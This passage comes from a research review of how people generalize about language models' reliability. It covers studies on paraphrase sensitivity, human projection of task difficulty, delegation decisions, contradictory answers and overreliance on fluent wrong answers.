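| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose for it when mistakes have serious consequences.

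This is the study's best-known result and its weakest. At 99%, only 0.013 separates GPT-4 from Alpaca, a much less capable model. Wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones at that threshold, so the score almost entirely measures people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that, on the questions it failed, people's average belief that it would answer correctly was about 62%, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The team used 500 pairs of questions and printed no margins of error with the scores. The fewer mistakes a model makes, the fewer pairs its score at 99% depends on.

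The reversal also appears only at very high thresholds. GPT-4 was still the best model at 90%. When the team repeated the analysis with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, GPT-4 was also the best at 95% and came last only at 99%.

The beliefs weren't observed directly either, since no respondent judged these eight models on these 500 pairs. BERT predicted whether a belief would change, and the team then adjusted the belief using the survey's averages for right and wrong first answers. A model could therefore affect the simulated beliefs only by which first questions it got right. Since the team paired the questions at random, a model that is right more often raises beliefs about all its other answers, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 could come last at 99% for this reason alone, even if its mistakes were no harder to foresee than Alpaca's.

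That is still a real danger, because someone who has mostly seen successes will be less prepared for a failure. But GPT-4 also fails less often, and the score does not reflect this at 99%, where it is close to an average per mistake. Suppose a weak model fails 600 questions out of 1,000 and a strong one fails 200, and that users hand over 61% of the questions the weak model fails and 62% of those the strong model fails. These numbers are invented, except for the two percentages. The users would receive 366 wrong answers from the weak model and 124 from the strong one, about a third as many, even though the strong model has the worse score.

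Participants in the study didn't actually hand any questions over to a model. The threshold turns their beliefs into hypothetical decisions, and a person who insists on 99% would not hand over a question that they think the model has a 62% chance of getting right. So the study shows that people generalize in regular ways, which can lead them to expect right answers where the model gives wrong ones. It doesn't establish that GPT-4 was worse than Alpaca for cautious users.

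### Two questions about a football team

Some of the failures in the study involved real respondents rather than simulated beliefs. The one closest to a paraphrase comes from a task about tracking objects that people swap. In one question, Alice, Bob and Claire play on the same football team, with Alice at fullback and Claire on the left wing. The players trade positions several times, starting with Alice and Claire, and the model has to give Claire's final position. Llama-2 70B got this right. Another question has the same three people and the same opening trade, but Alice starts on the right wing and Claire as a striker, and the model has to give Alice's final position. Respondents who saw the correct answer about Claire became more confident that the model would get the question about Alice right, but it got that question wrong.

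A person who can follow the trades in one of these two questions can follow them in the other, barring a slip. The questions aren't paraphrases, because their starting positions and correct answers differ, but a user would have as little reason as with paraphrases to expect an AI to get one right and the other wrong.

A single pair proves little about the model. Guessing at random among the three positions would get Claire right and Alice wrong about 22% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also picked this pair to illustrate failure, so it can't show how often near-identical questions have different outcomes. GPT-5's results on rephrased instructions are better evidence of that. About 3% of the time, a success with the original wording was followed by a failure on a rephrasing. Together with the respondents' reaction, this result gives a plausible account of how wording misleads people, but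 the two findings come from different models, tasks and years.

### Generalizing about people

People may be bad at predicting anyone's next answer, whether human or AI. In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues compared beliefs about language models with beliefs about other humans. They used two tasks, school chemistry and logical deduction, and collected 300 answers from 15 people. Survey respondents knew they were seeing answers from both humans and AI systems, but not which were which.

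Across 585 pairs of questions, respondents' beliefs about whether the next answer would be right were better calibrated for humans than for language models. Human answers were right more often than model answers when respondents were confident they would be right, and wrong more often when respondents expected them to be wrong. For the models, confidence was less clearly linked to actual success.

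The respondents didn't know who had answered, so they couldn't have used one rule for people and another for AI. With the same habits of generalizing, they predicted people's answers better than AI's, as one would expect if they assumed that whatever is hard for a person is hard for a machine. But with only 15 people answering and two subjects, the comparison could easily give a different result elsewhere.

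### After more than one answer

People in the main survey made each judgment after seeing a single answer, whereas most chatbot users have seen hundreds. All eight models in the survey date from 2023 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. *PredictaBoard* (2025) cites the survey, but it is a benchmark of how predictable models' scores are and doesn't study what people predict.

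Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to predict. In Gans's bridge analogy, spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, and doubling the number of supports shortens them to 1 and 4 metres. Every crossing becomes safer, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. The theory can't settle whether real models have improved this evenly, which is an empirical question. Users may have changed too, and Vafa and colleagues expect the human generalization function to shift as people get to know the technology.

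Several recent experiments show people more than one answer. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants watched ten attempts, of which nine, seven or five succeeded. With a 50-cent reward for each new success, their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, so these bids correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%, compared with the 90%, 70% and 50% success rates participants had just seen. The low level of the bids may not mean much, because bids also reflect caution about money and doubts about one's own prompt. The small differences between the bids are more informative, since a 40-point drop in the observed success rate lowered bids by the equivalent of only 12 points.

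Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found similarly slow learning in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks, for ten rounds each. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 30% on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

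The benchmark for rational learning was the calculation used above for seven answers out of ten. If a person starts with belief p₀, held as firmly as if it came from S earlier answers, then after c correct answers and w wrong ones the belief should be

(S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + w).

On average, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as this calculation implies. In the example above, one error should lower a belief from 70% to 64%, but the typical participant would have lowered it to about 67%. Vafa and colleagues suggest that, under certain assumptions, this kind of calculation might be used to predict people's beliefs after many answers from their beliefs after one. People seem to learn more slowly than it would predict.

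Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, arguing that the tasks were unrelated and a rational person would start afresh. That seems too strict. As far as participants knew, the same system was doing all three tasks, and with real systems, doing well at one task is often some evidence of doing well at another. In this experiment it wasn't, because the team had set the accuracy for each task separately.

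The experiment also supports an assumption Vafa and colleagues had to make, that people decide whether to hand over a question based on their beliefs about the assistant. When a participant's belief was 10 points higher, the odds that they would let the assistant answer rose by nearly a fifth. Participants who were more confident in their own ability handed over fewer questions.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis by the same team, separates the rounds behind the "half as far" average by whether participants changed their estimate. In 67.3% of rounds, they didn't. When they did, they moved almost as far as the benchmark required, although selecting only those rounds inevitably makes people look more responsive. Most random pairs of questions in the 2024 survey also left beliefs unchanged, but those questions were often unrelated. In the reanalysis, the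 answer and the prediction concerned the same task, so irrelevance can't explain why estimates stayed the same.

Rounding might explain why participants left the slider where it was, since someone whose belief slips from 70% to 68% may not bother to move it. But participants who never moved it in 30 rounds also finished with worse estimates than the others. Both groups began roughly 30 points from the assistant's true accuracy. Those who never moved the slider were still 30 points away at the end, while the others had come within 21.

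People may react more strongly to an assistant's mistakes than surprise alone explains. In the reanalysis, participants' odds of changing their estimate were 12% lower after a right answer than after a wrong one, even after adjusting for how far each result was from what they expected. The remaining difference is small and could come from participants whose estimates were already near the top of the scale.

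All of these participants learned whether the AI had been right, which users often don't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people a series of five conversations with an AI adviser about reasoning questions. In the earlier conversations, some advisers were instructed to argue for the right answer every time, and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the adviser's record no longer helped them. A model that fails only in some wordings should be even harder to catch than an adviser that is always wrong, because its users have far fewer errors to notice.

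People can get much better at predicting whether an AI's answer is correct if they have feedback and a usable clue. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants made this judgment over 50 rounds, using the AI's stated confidence as a clue. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. Even when the confidence signal was reversed, so that high confidence went with wrong answers, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%.

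Users have no comparable clue to whether a particular wording will work. In experiments by Leidinger and colleagues, short prompts, common words and plain sentences didn't reliably do better. Gans derives a limit on how fast even a sophisticated user can learn where a model is reliable. The limit is tightest when requests vary in many ways and reliability changes sharply between similar requests. Rewording a request in ordinary language fits both conditions well.

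## What do people conclude when an AI fails an easy task or passes a hard one?

Users can't predict which wordings will work, but they can usually judge how hard a task would be for a person, and many use that to guess what an AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this habit human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. They tested it with school maths problems, a long series of delegation decisions, and a parenting chatbot that had misunderstood real questions. The chatbot experiment is especially relevant to paraphrases because its mistakes came in pairs where two users had asked for much the same thing in different words.

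### One ability and one scale of difficulty

The theory starts from how a teacher judges pupils. Each pupil has an ability, θ, each problem has a difficulty, δ, and the chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A teacher who thinks this way learns more when a pupil fails an easy problem or passes a hard one, because almost everyone passes easy problems and those who pass hard ones are mostly able.

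Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 90% and 20% (these numbers are invented). Weak pupils therefore fail easy problems ten times as often as strong ones, so after one such failure, the teacher should think there is a 1 in 11 chance that the pupil is strong.

| The teacher sees… | Chance that the pupil is strong | Chance of solving the next hard problem |
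|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| A failure on an easy problem | 9% | 25% |
| A failure on a hard problem | 20% | 32% |
| A success on an easy problem | 52% | 51% |
| A success on a hard problem | 80% | 68% |

An easy failure is stronger evidence of low ability than a hard failure, and a hard success is stronger evidence of high ability than an easy one. (Dreyfuss and Raux print their condition for failures with the inequality reversed, but their prediction needs the version in the table, and the logistic curve common in educational testing produces it.)

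This is a sound way to judge pupils. It goes wrong with an AI if the user also assumes that the AI's hard problems are the same as a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a user perceives as a mixture:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for the AI).

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. The formula comes from modeling a user who has only a vague impression of what is hard for an AI and otherwise relies on what is hard for people. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ is.

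If a model fails one problem in five at every level of difficulty, failing an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing a hard one, and a user who reacts like the teacher in the table will dismiss the model too quickly. But Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Most users know little about how an AI was trained, so how hard a task is for people is a natural place to start. Users could instead learn about each kind of task separately, which would avoid the error but take longer. Gans assumes that users must learn this way.

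### 414 maths problems

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people didn't predict the AI's success. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school, to adults online and to ChatGPT 3.5. The adults solved 67% and ChatGPT solved 82%. People's success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the problems to 21% on the hardest, while ChatGPT failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

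That flat pattern was found in one model from August 2023. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested GPT-4, which made few mistakes, and Google's Bard, which did succeed less often on tasks that humans find harder. Their estimates imply that Bard scored roughly 20 points lower on the hardest tenth of tasks than on the easiest tenth, so a user who expected Bard to struggle where humans do would have been partly right.

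They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen test-taker. Neither group knew about the other. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. When 10% more people had failed a problem, participants' estimates were 6.7 points lower for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% of the hardest, which was too low.

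The estimates accounted for 39% of the variation in people's success but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. The comparison is a little unfair because the human figure for each problem was an average over dozens of people, while ChatGPT's was a single right or wrong answer, but 0.2% is still close to zero.

The slope may be weaker for ChatGPT because participants thought it was very good at maths, rather than because they projected less onto it. Among participants predicting a person, the most optimistic tenth lowered their estimates by about 3.5 points for each additional 10% of people who had failed. That is almost the same as the group predicting ChatGPT, so both may have been applying the same rule.

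In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a very hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and revised their estimate. As the theory predicts, a success on a hard problem raised estimates more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more than a failure on a hard one. Based on the estimated slopes, these differences were about 13 and 5 points, compared with about 16 and 11 points for predictions about people.

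So easy mistakes hurt ChatGPT's reputation only slightly more than hard ones did. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalize directly between similar problems. People were always predicting performance on a hard problem, which was more similar to a hard failure than to an easy one, and this would have offset part of the extra damage from easy mistakes. Generalizing between similar problems would also fit the survey by Vafa and colleagues, where answers to randomly chosen questions mostly left beliefs unchanged.

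With paraphrases, the two effects should work together. A user who sees a model fail a simple request would lower their estimate of its general ability, and would also expect it to fail other wordings of that request because they are so similar. The user would then have two reasons to give up when another wording might have worked. This follows from Dreyfuss and Raux's account, but they didn't test it.

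### Sixty decisions about delegation

Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that projection can persist even after people have seen more than one result, and their next experiment shows why. People solved the easy problems 78% of the time and the hard ones 23% of the time, while the AI solved 66% of both. With ten problems of each kind, the best plan was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1.

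A user who projects completely (λ = 1) can't settle on the best plan for which tasks to give the AI. They see the AI solve far more hard tasks than people do, conclude that it is more able, and expect it to do better on easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a user ends up giving the AI either every task or none. Giving it none is always stable, because someone who never uses the AI never sees evidence that it would help.

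In the experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a random person or the AI, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind. For half of the participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, it was a "black box", and the instructions avoided comparing it to a human.

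Of the participants who dealt with Morgan, 34% handed over both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best plan. Of those who dealt with the black box, 15% handed over both kinds and 73% chose the best plan.

Only 117 people took part in this version, so the difference between 34% and 15% is about 20 people against 9. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less complete delegation with the black box, but no increase in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so in the second round they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". Misjudged difficulty is a plausible explanation for the earlier result, but they arrived at it after seeing that result, and the improvement in best choices needs a larger test.

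More than half of the Morgan group still found the best plan, which the theory rules out for anyone who projects completely. Most people must therefore project only partly, or stop projecting once they have seen enough results. Those who gave everything to Morgan lost only 1.2 correct answers out of 20, a gap that is hard to notice from 30 problems of each kind.

The presentation may have worked partly by making people more optimistic. Before the first decision, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and the black box to solve 75%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 71% and 61%. The true figure was 66%. Someone with a low opinion of the AI will keep the easy problems for people whether or not they project. But the difference in complete delegation hardly changed when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for starting beliefs. In the earlier sample, people who thought Morgan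 was good at easy problems also tended to think it was good at hard ones, even at the end. With the black box, that correlation had almost disappeared by then, as one would expect if people had stopped projecting.

Other studies give little evidence that a human-like design makes an AI seem more able. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with different versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied its response speed and asked friendly questions. People rated it more human-like than the plainest version, but not more intelligent or competent, and their trust did not rise in every country.

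In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant built into a Reddit page. Among people who found it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more like a person also tended to think it cared about their interests, but they didn't reliably think it was more capable. This correlation doesn't establish what caused what.

Neither study measured how people generalize from one task to another, so neither contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux. But they make it harder to say what the Morgan experiment changed. "Black box" isn't a neutral name and may have reminded people that they didn't know how the AI worked. Removing a name and a logo from an ordinary chatbot might have a much smaller effect. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 68% of 1,100 people rated a chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like after about four minutes,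 although its instructions forbade it to pretend to be human.

### Baby food and car seats

The parenting chatbot, Dewey, belongs to the website ParentData.org. Its creators summarized the site's articles as a list of questions and answers, and people checked the answers. When a parent types a question, Dewey finds the closest question on the list, using a numerical measure of text similarity, and shows its answer. Most of its answers are useful, and its typical mistake is to show a good answer to a different question from the one the parent asked.

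One parent asked, "What's the best car seat to buy?" and got advice on brands of baby food. Another asked, "Which is the best car seat" and was told that the back seat is the safest place to install one. Neither answer helps a parent choose a car seat, but a distracted shop assistant might conceivably give the second.

Dreyfuss and Raux chose five pairs like this from Dewey's records. In each pair, two users wanted the same information and both got a useless answer, but one misunderstanding looked more human. On average, parents who rated the conversations put the chance that a reasonable person would make the same mistake at 29% for the more human-looking mistakes and 20% for the stranger ones.

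The experiment had 905 participants who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, on cold medicine, cycling during pregnancy and white noise machines, followed by two useless ones, which contained the more human-looking mistakes for one group and the stranger mistakes for the other. After the first useless answer, the group that saw stranger mistakes estimated Dewey's accuracy to be about 14 points lower than the other group did. Over both useless answers, that group's trust fell by 75% more than the other group's.

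At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the stranger mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its accuracy can't explain the gap. The extra people who turned it down were underrelying on it, since it usually gives good answers. They may not have lost much, because the articles were good too. The result for later use is also fragile because it depends on about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other. The researchers recognized them by their internet addresses, which would miss anyone who switched connections.

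Both sets of answers were unhelpful, but in all five pairs parents rated the stranger of the two less useful on average, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. No single difference was statistically significant, and Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, but parents may have lost some trust because the stranger answers were slightly worse.

The experiment has two larger limits as evidence about paraphrases. First, some of the paired questions are related but differ in meaning. For instance, one parent asked how soon a woman can get pregnant after giving birth, and the other asked how soon it is safe. Second, each participant saw only one question from any pair, so nobody saw Dewey answer one wording correctly and fail another. The experiment shows that a change of wording can produce a stranger mistake and that people lose more trust after stranger mistakes, but it doesn't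 show how they react to the inconsistency itself.

Today's language models compose their own answers, and many of their failures look like ordinary human mistakes. A person might also write an article that is fifty words too short, so by this logic that error should do little damage to trust, if the user notices it at all. Advice to walk to the car wash and leave the car at home should damage trust much more, because a person would be unlikely to give it.

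In an interview with Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggested that developers could penalize mistakes more heavily during training if they do more damage to trust. *Cognitive Dark Matter* expresses a similar hope for AI systems that "fail better", in ways that people can anticipate. But a model whose mistakes all look human could gain trust without becoming more accurate.

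One bad answer can also be enough to make people stop working with an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players had AI teammates that could answer without asking them first. A team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. The guess was understandable given the clue, but it looked absurd next to the right answer.

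Overall, though, the teams responded mostly to an AI's recent accuracy. Compared with a strategy that had perfect hindsight, they muted the AI too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. Underreliance was the larger error when it happened, because teams that muted too early did so by almost ten questions on average in a twenty-question game.

### When easy mistakes made little difference

Anthis and colleagues expected their experiment with diagrams to show the same aversion to easy mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux's results gave them reason to, as did *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 225 people judged programs that sorted sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Three of the programs were right 73% of the time, but people thought the one that failed on easy sentences was less accurate than those that failed on difficult or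 impossible ones. They may simply have noticed fewer of the other two programs' mistakes, because neither label looks wrong for a sentence like "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

Anthis and colleagues used diagrams that ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. People bid less after seeing more failures, but which diagrams the tool failed on hardly mattered. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it was no larger among people who had seen several failures.

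Participants' stated views of AI depended on which failures they had seen. They rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task, and the change in their ratings differed between the two groups. The evidence is modest (one-sided p = 0.036), but it fits the idea that people treat failures on easy tasks as a sign of low general ability.

Anthis and colleagues explain the bids using two properties of an AI's pattern of errors. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user already expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about where the tool works and where it doesn't. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people use one without hesitation because they know what it can do. People learn a pattern faster when it matches their expectations, but they can also learn a strange one if it is obvious enough.

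The errors in the diagram experiment were fairly obvious. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so the failures came close together at one end of the sequence. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones could have worked out the pattern, then bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones. The bids covered two easy diagrams, four medium ones and two hard ones, so these changes could have cancelled out in the average. Someone who assumed that the tool finds the same diagrams hard as people do would have bid less for all of them. Readers can't tell these two reactions apart from the averages, but they might be able to from separate bids for the easy and hard diagrams.

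The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the maths experiment, an easy failure lowered people's estimates of the chance of success by about 5 points more than a hard one did. With a 50-cent reward, a 5-point drop is worth about 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues found a difference of about 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the true difference could be close to 3 cents or zero. Their experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

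The gap between easy and hard was also narrower with the diagrams. Most adults could draw seven boxes and a fork, whereas three-quarters failed the hard maths problems. Each participant also saw ten results instead of one, so they had less need to guess at the AI's general ability.

Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference, possibly because those who have heard about AI's odd failures are less shocked by them. Anthis and colleagues found this pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it is tentative.

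Errors that depend on wording lack both alignment, because people expect two paraphrases to get the same answer, and clarity, because little in the wording shows which one will fail. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment on a similar case, in which errors occur at random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than one that is surprising but clear. Reliance could fall this way only if users can see that the output is wrong, which is easy with a diagram but much harder with a question they couldn't have answered themselves.

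## Does uneven performance make people accept wrong answers?

Researchers could test this directly by asking a model the same question in two wordings, getting one right answer and one wrong one, and recording which people accept. Nobody seems to have published this exact experiment. In a few similar experiments, people saw contradictory answers to a question asked in a single wording. They often became more cautious, but the contradiction didn't help them much in working out which answer was wrong.

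In *One vs. Many* (2024), 252 people named the European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and answered again. Some passages correctly named the UK, and others named Germany. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the AI's. When three passages disagreed, the majority counts as the AI's answer.

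| | No passage disagreed | Two passages against one |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

A dissenting passage made people less willing to accept the AI's errors, but also less willing to accept its corrections, by about the same amount. The groups are small, and the difference in the first row could be chance. More than two-thirds of the people in that row abandoned their correct answer even though a passage supported it. Some participants chose the answer that most passages gave, and one was confident in Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages".

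Taking a majority vote among a model's answers works only if the model is right more often than it is wrong. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer to a question and, in separate displays, two sets of ten answers to the same question. One question was a riddle about which of three women has an elder brother. Clarissa is the youngest in her family and has a brother, while Keira is the oldest in hers, so Keira can't be the answer. GPT-4 still began eight of the ten answers in one display by naming Keira, so a user who followed the majority would have chosen the wrong woman.

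Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the model, but 19 participants are too few to rule out an effect. The interviews are more informative. One participant would trust a single answer for lack of anything better, but would conclude from several different answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another would not check Google if the main answer stayed the same. A third thought the variety showed that the model knew a lot.

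Larger experiments have tested contradictions inside a single answer. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), 604 people answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contained the claims that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is banned. Participants chose Theta's answer 85% of the time when it was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Someone who ignored Theta would have matched it half the time, so the contradictions removed about two-thirds of its influence. Whether Theta was right had no reliable effect on whether people agreed with it.

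In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had found a smaller effect using the same questions with 308 people. Participants accepted 83% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation and 70% of those with a self-contradictory one. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, each for a different question, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. The later experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned the contradictions at random.

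### Asking once and asking twice

A careful reader can spot a contradiction within one answer, but finding one between answers to two wordings requires asking again, and people often see no reason to. The 192 users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often verified answers that mattered to them personally or at work, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. People may skip even a check that takes one click. Kim and colleagues' participants got links to sources with half of the answers, and 189 of the 308 never opened one.

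How much rewording a question would help depends on why the first answer was wrong. With Model B, the hypothetical model that fails on particular wordings, rewording usually brings out the right answer. The two answers then conflict, so the user knows to check them. With Model A, which fails on whole tasks, rewording may produce the same wrong answer, which will probably make the user more confident in it.

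In the earlier figures for school maths, GPT-4.1 got about 10% of all wordings wrong, and in about 4% of pairs it answered the first wording wrongly and the second correctly. This suggests that a second wording would bring out the right answer after roughly 40% of errors. Two different wrong answers would also alert the user, so a larger share of errors would produce some warning. But a right answer followed by a wrong one is just as common, so the order of the answers doesn't show which is right.

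In 2024, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work on this problem with ChatGPT. Each person had three questions and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in nine. They felt about as confident in those nine answers as in the 33 correct ones.

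The participants then tried the same questions again, with suggestions for challenging ChatGPT or asking it to explain itself. In 47 repeat attempts, only three final answers changed, all from wrong to right. Confidence changed much more often, rising in 19 cases and falling in eight. Some people said they became more confident partly because ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

Asking again did help one participant, who wanted to know whether Tesla had shown its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, which would not have appeared if ChatGPT had repeated 2008, and got the right answer after three more rounds of checking individual facts.

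Professional testers can be misled in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* reports results for twelve models, each run three times on an educational assessment task. Several models were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed it entirely on at least one run. A tester who ran them only once might have ranked them among the best.

### When models stopped declining to answer

When a model doesn't answer a question, that can warn users even if they ask only once. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) traced how such non-answers changed across 32 models from 2020 to 2023. They tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text, with 15 natural wordings for each kind of task. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant,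 counting refusals and text that wasn't an answer as avoidant.

The early models avoided many questions, often by accident, because their output could not be read as an answer. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but also wrong more often, because they often gave plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

Imagine a model that gets 30 questions in 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. Its successor gets 60 right, avoids none and gets 40 wrong. Its accuracy has doubled, but so has the number of wrong answers that a user might believe. Zhou and colleagues track this with the share of failures that are actual wrong answers:

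incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect).

In the example, the share of failures that look like answers, rather than being obvious failures, rises from 20/70 (29%) for the early model to 100% for its successor.

Users who checked only the hard questions would still have missed some errors, because the models also failed some of the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, and science was the only subject in which it had a sizeable range of difficulty where it was almost always right. All the models did get worse as questions became harder for people, unlike ChatGPT in Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues covered a much wider range of difficulty, with sums of up to 100 digits.

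The trained models' performance also varied less across the 15 wordings, though some instability remained at every level of difficulty. Some wordings that did well on hard questions did worse on easy ones. A user who found a wording that worked on a hard problem and kept using it could have gotten more errors on simple requests.

In a separate survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' outputs were correct. People accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. On other questions, they often judged wrong answers to be correct. They could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder. Most of them were not experts, so the result is weak evidence about how well specialists check work in their own field.

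These models are now old, but Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of similar failures in later systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hand-picked examples can't show how often such failures happen. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) offers firmer evidence. The researchers removed faulty questions from sets of simple tasks and verified every remaining error by hand. Most of the apparent errors on the original sets came from faulty questions, but almost every leading model of early 2025 still made some real mistakes on almost every set.

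The best models have since become more accurate and more consistent. On prompts that set a word count, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed 96% of the original prompts and passed all ten related prompts in 88% of groups. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83% and 40%. Users of the stronger model have fewer wrong answers to accept, but they also see fewer failures that might remind them to check. Tests on models can't show whether people check less as a result, and Zhou and colleagues' survey on checking is too old to apply to today's systems.

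### Wrong answers at work

Professionals can also accept wrong answers from an AI on problems they would have solved alone. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. The researchers gave another group a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, because the solution depended on details in interview notes that changed the meaning of the figures in a spreadsheet. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

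The experiment shows that a fluent wrong answer can mislead people who are mostly able to do the task themselves. It is weaker evidence that uneven performance caused the error, because the consultants with the difficult case had not seen GPT-4 succeed at the other tasks immediately beforehand. A model that wrote equally well but was bad at everything might have misled them too.

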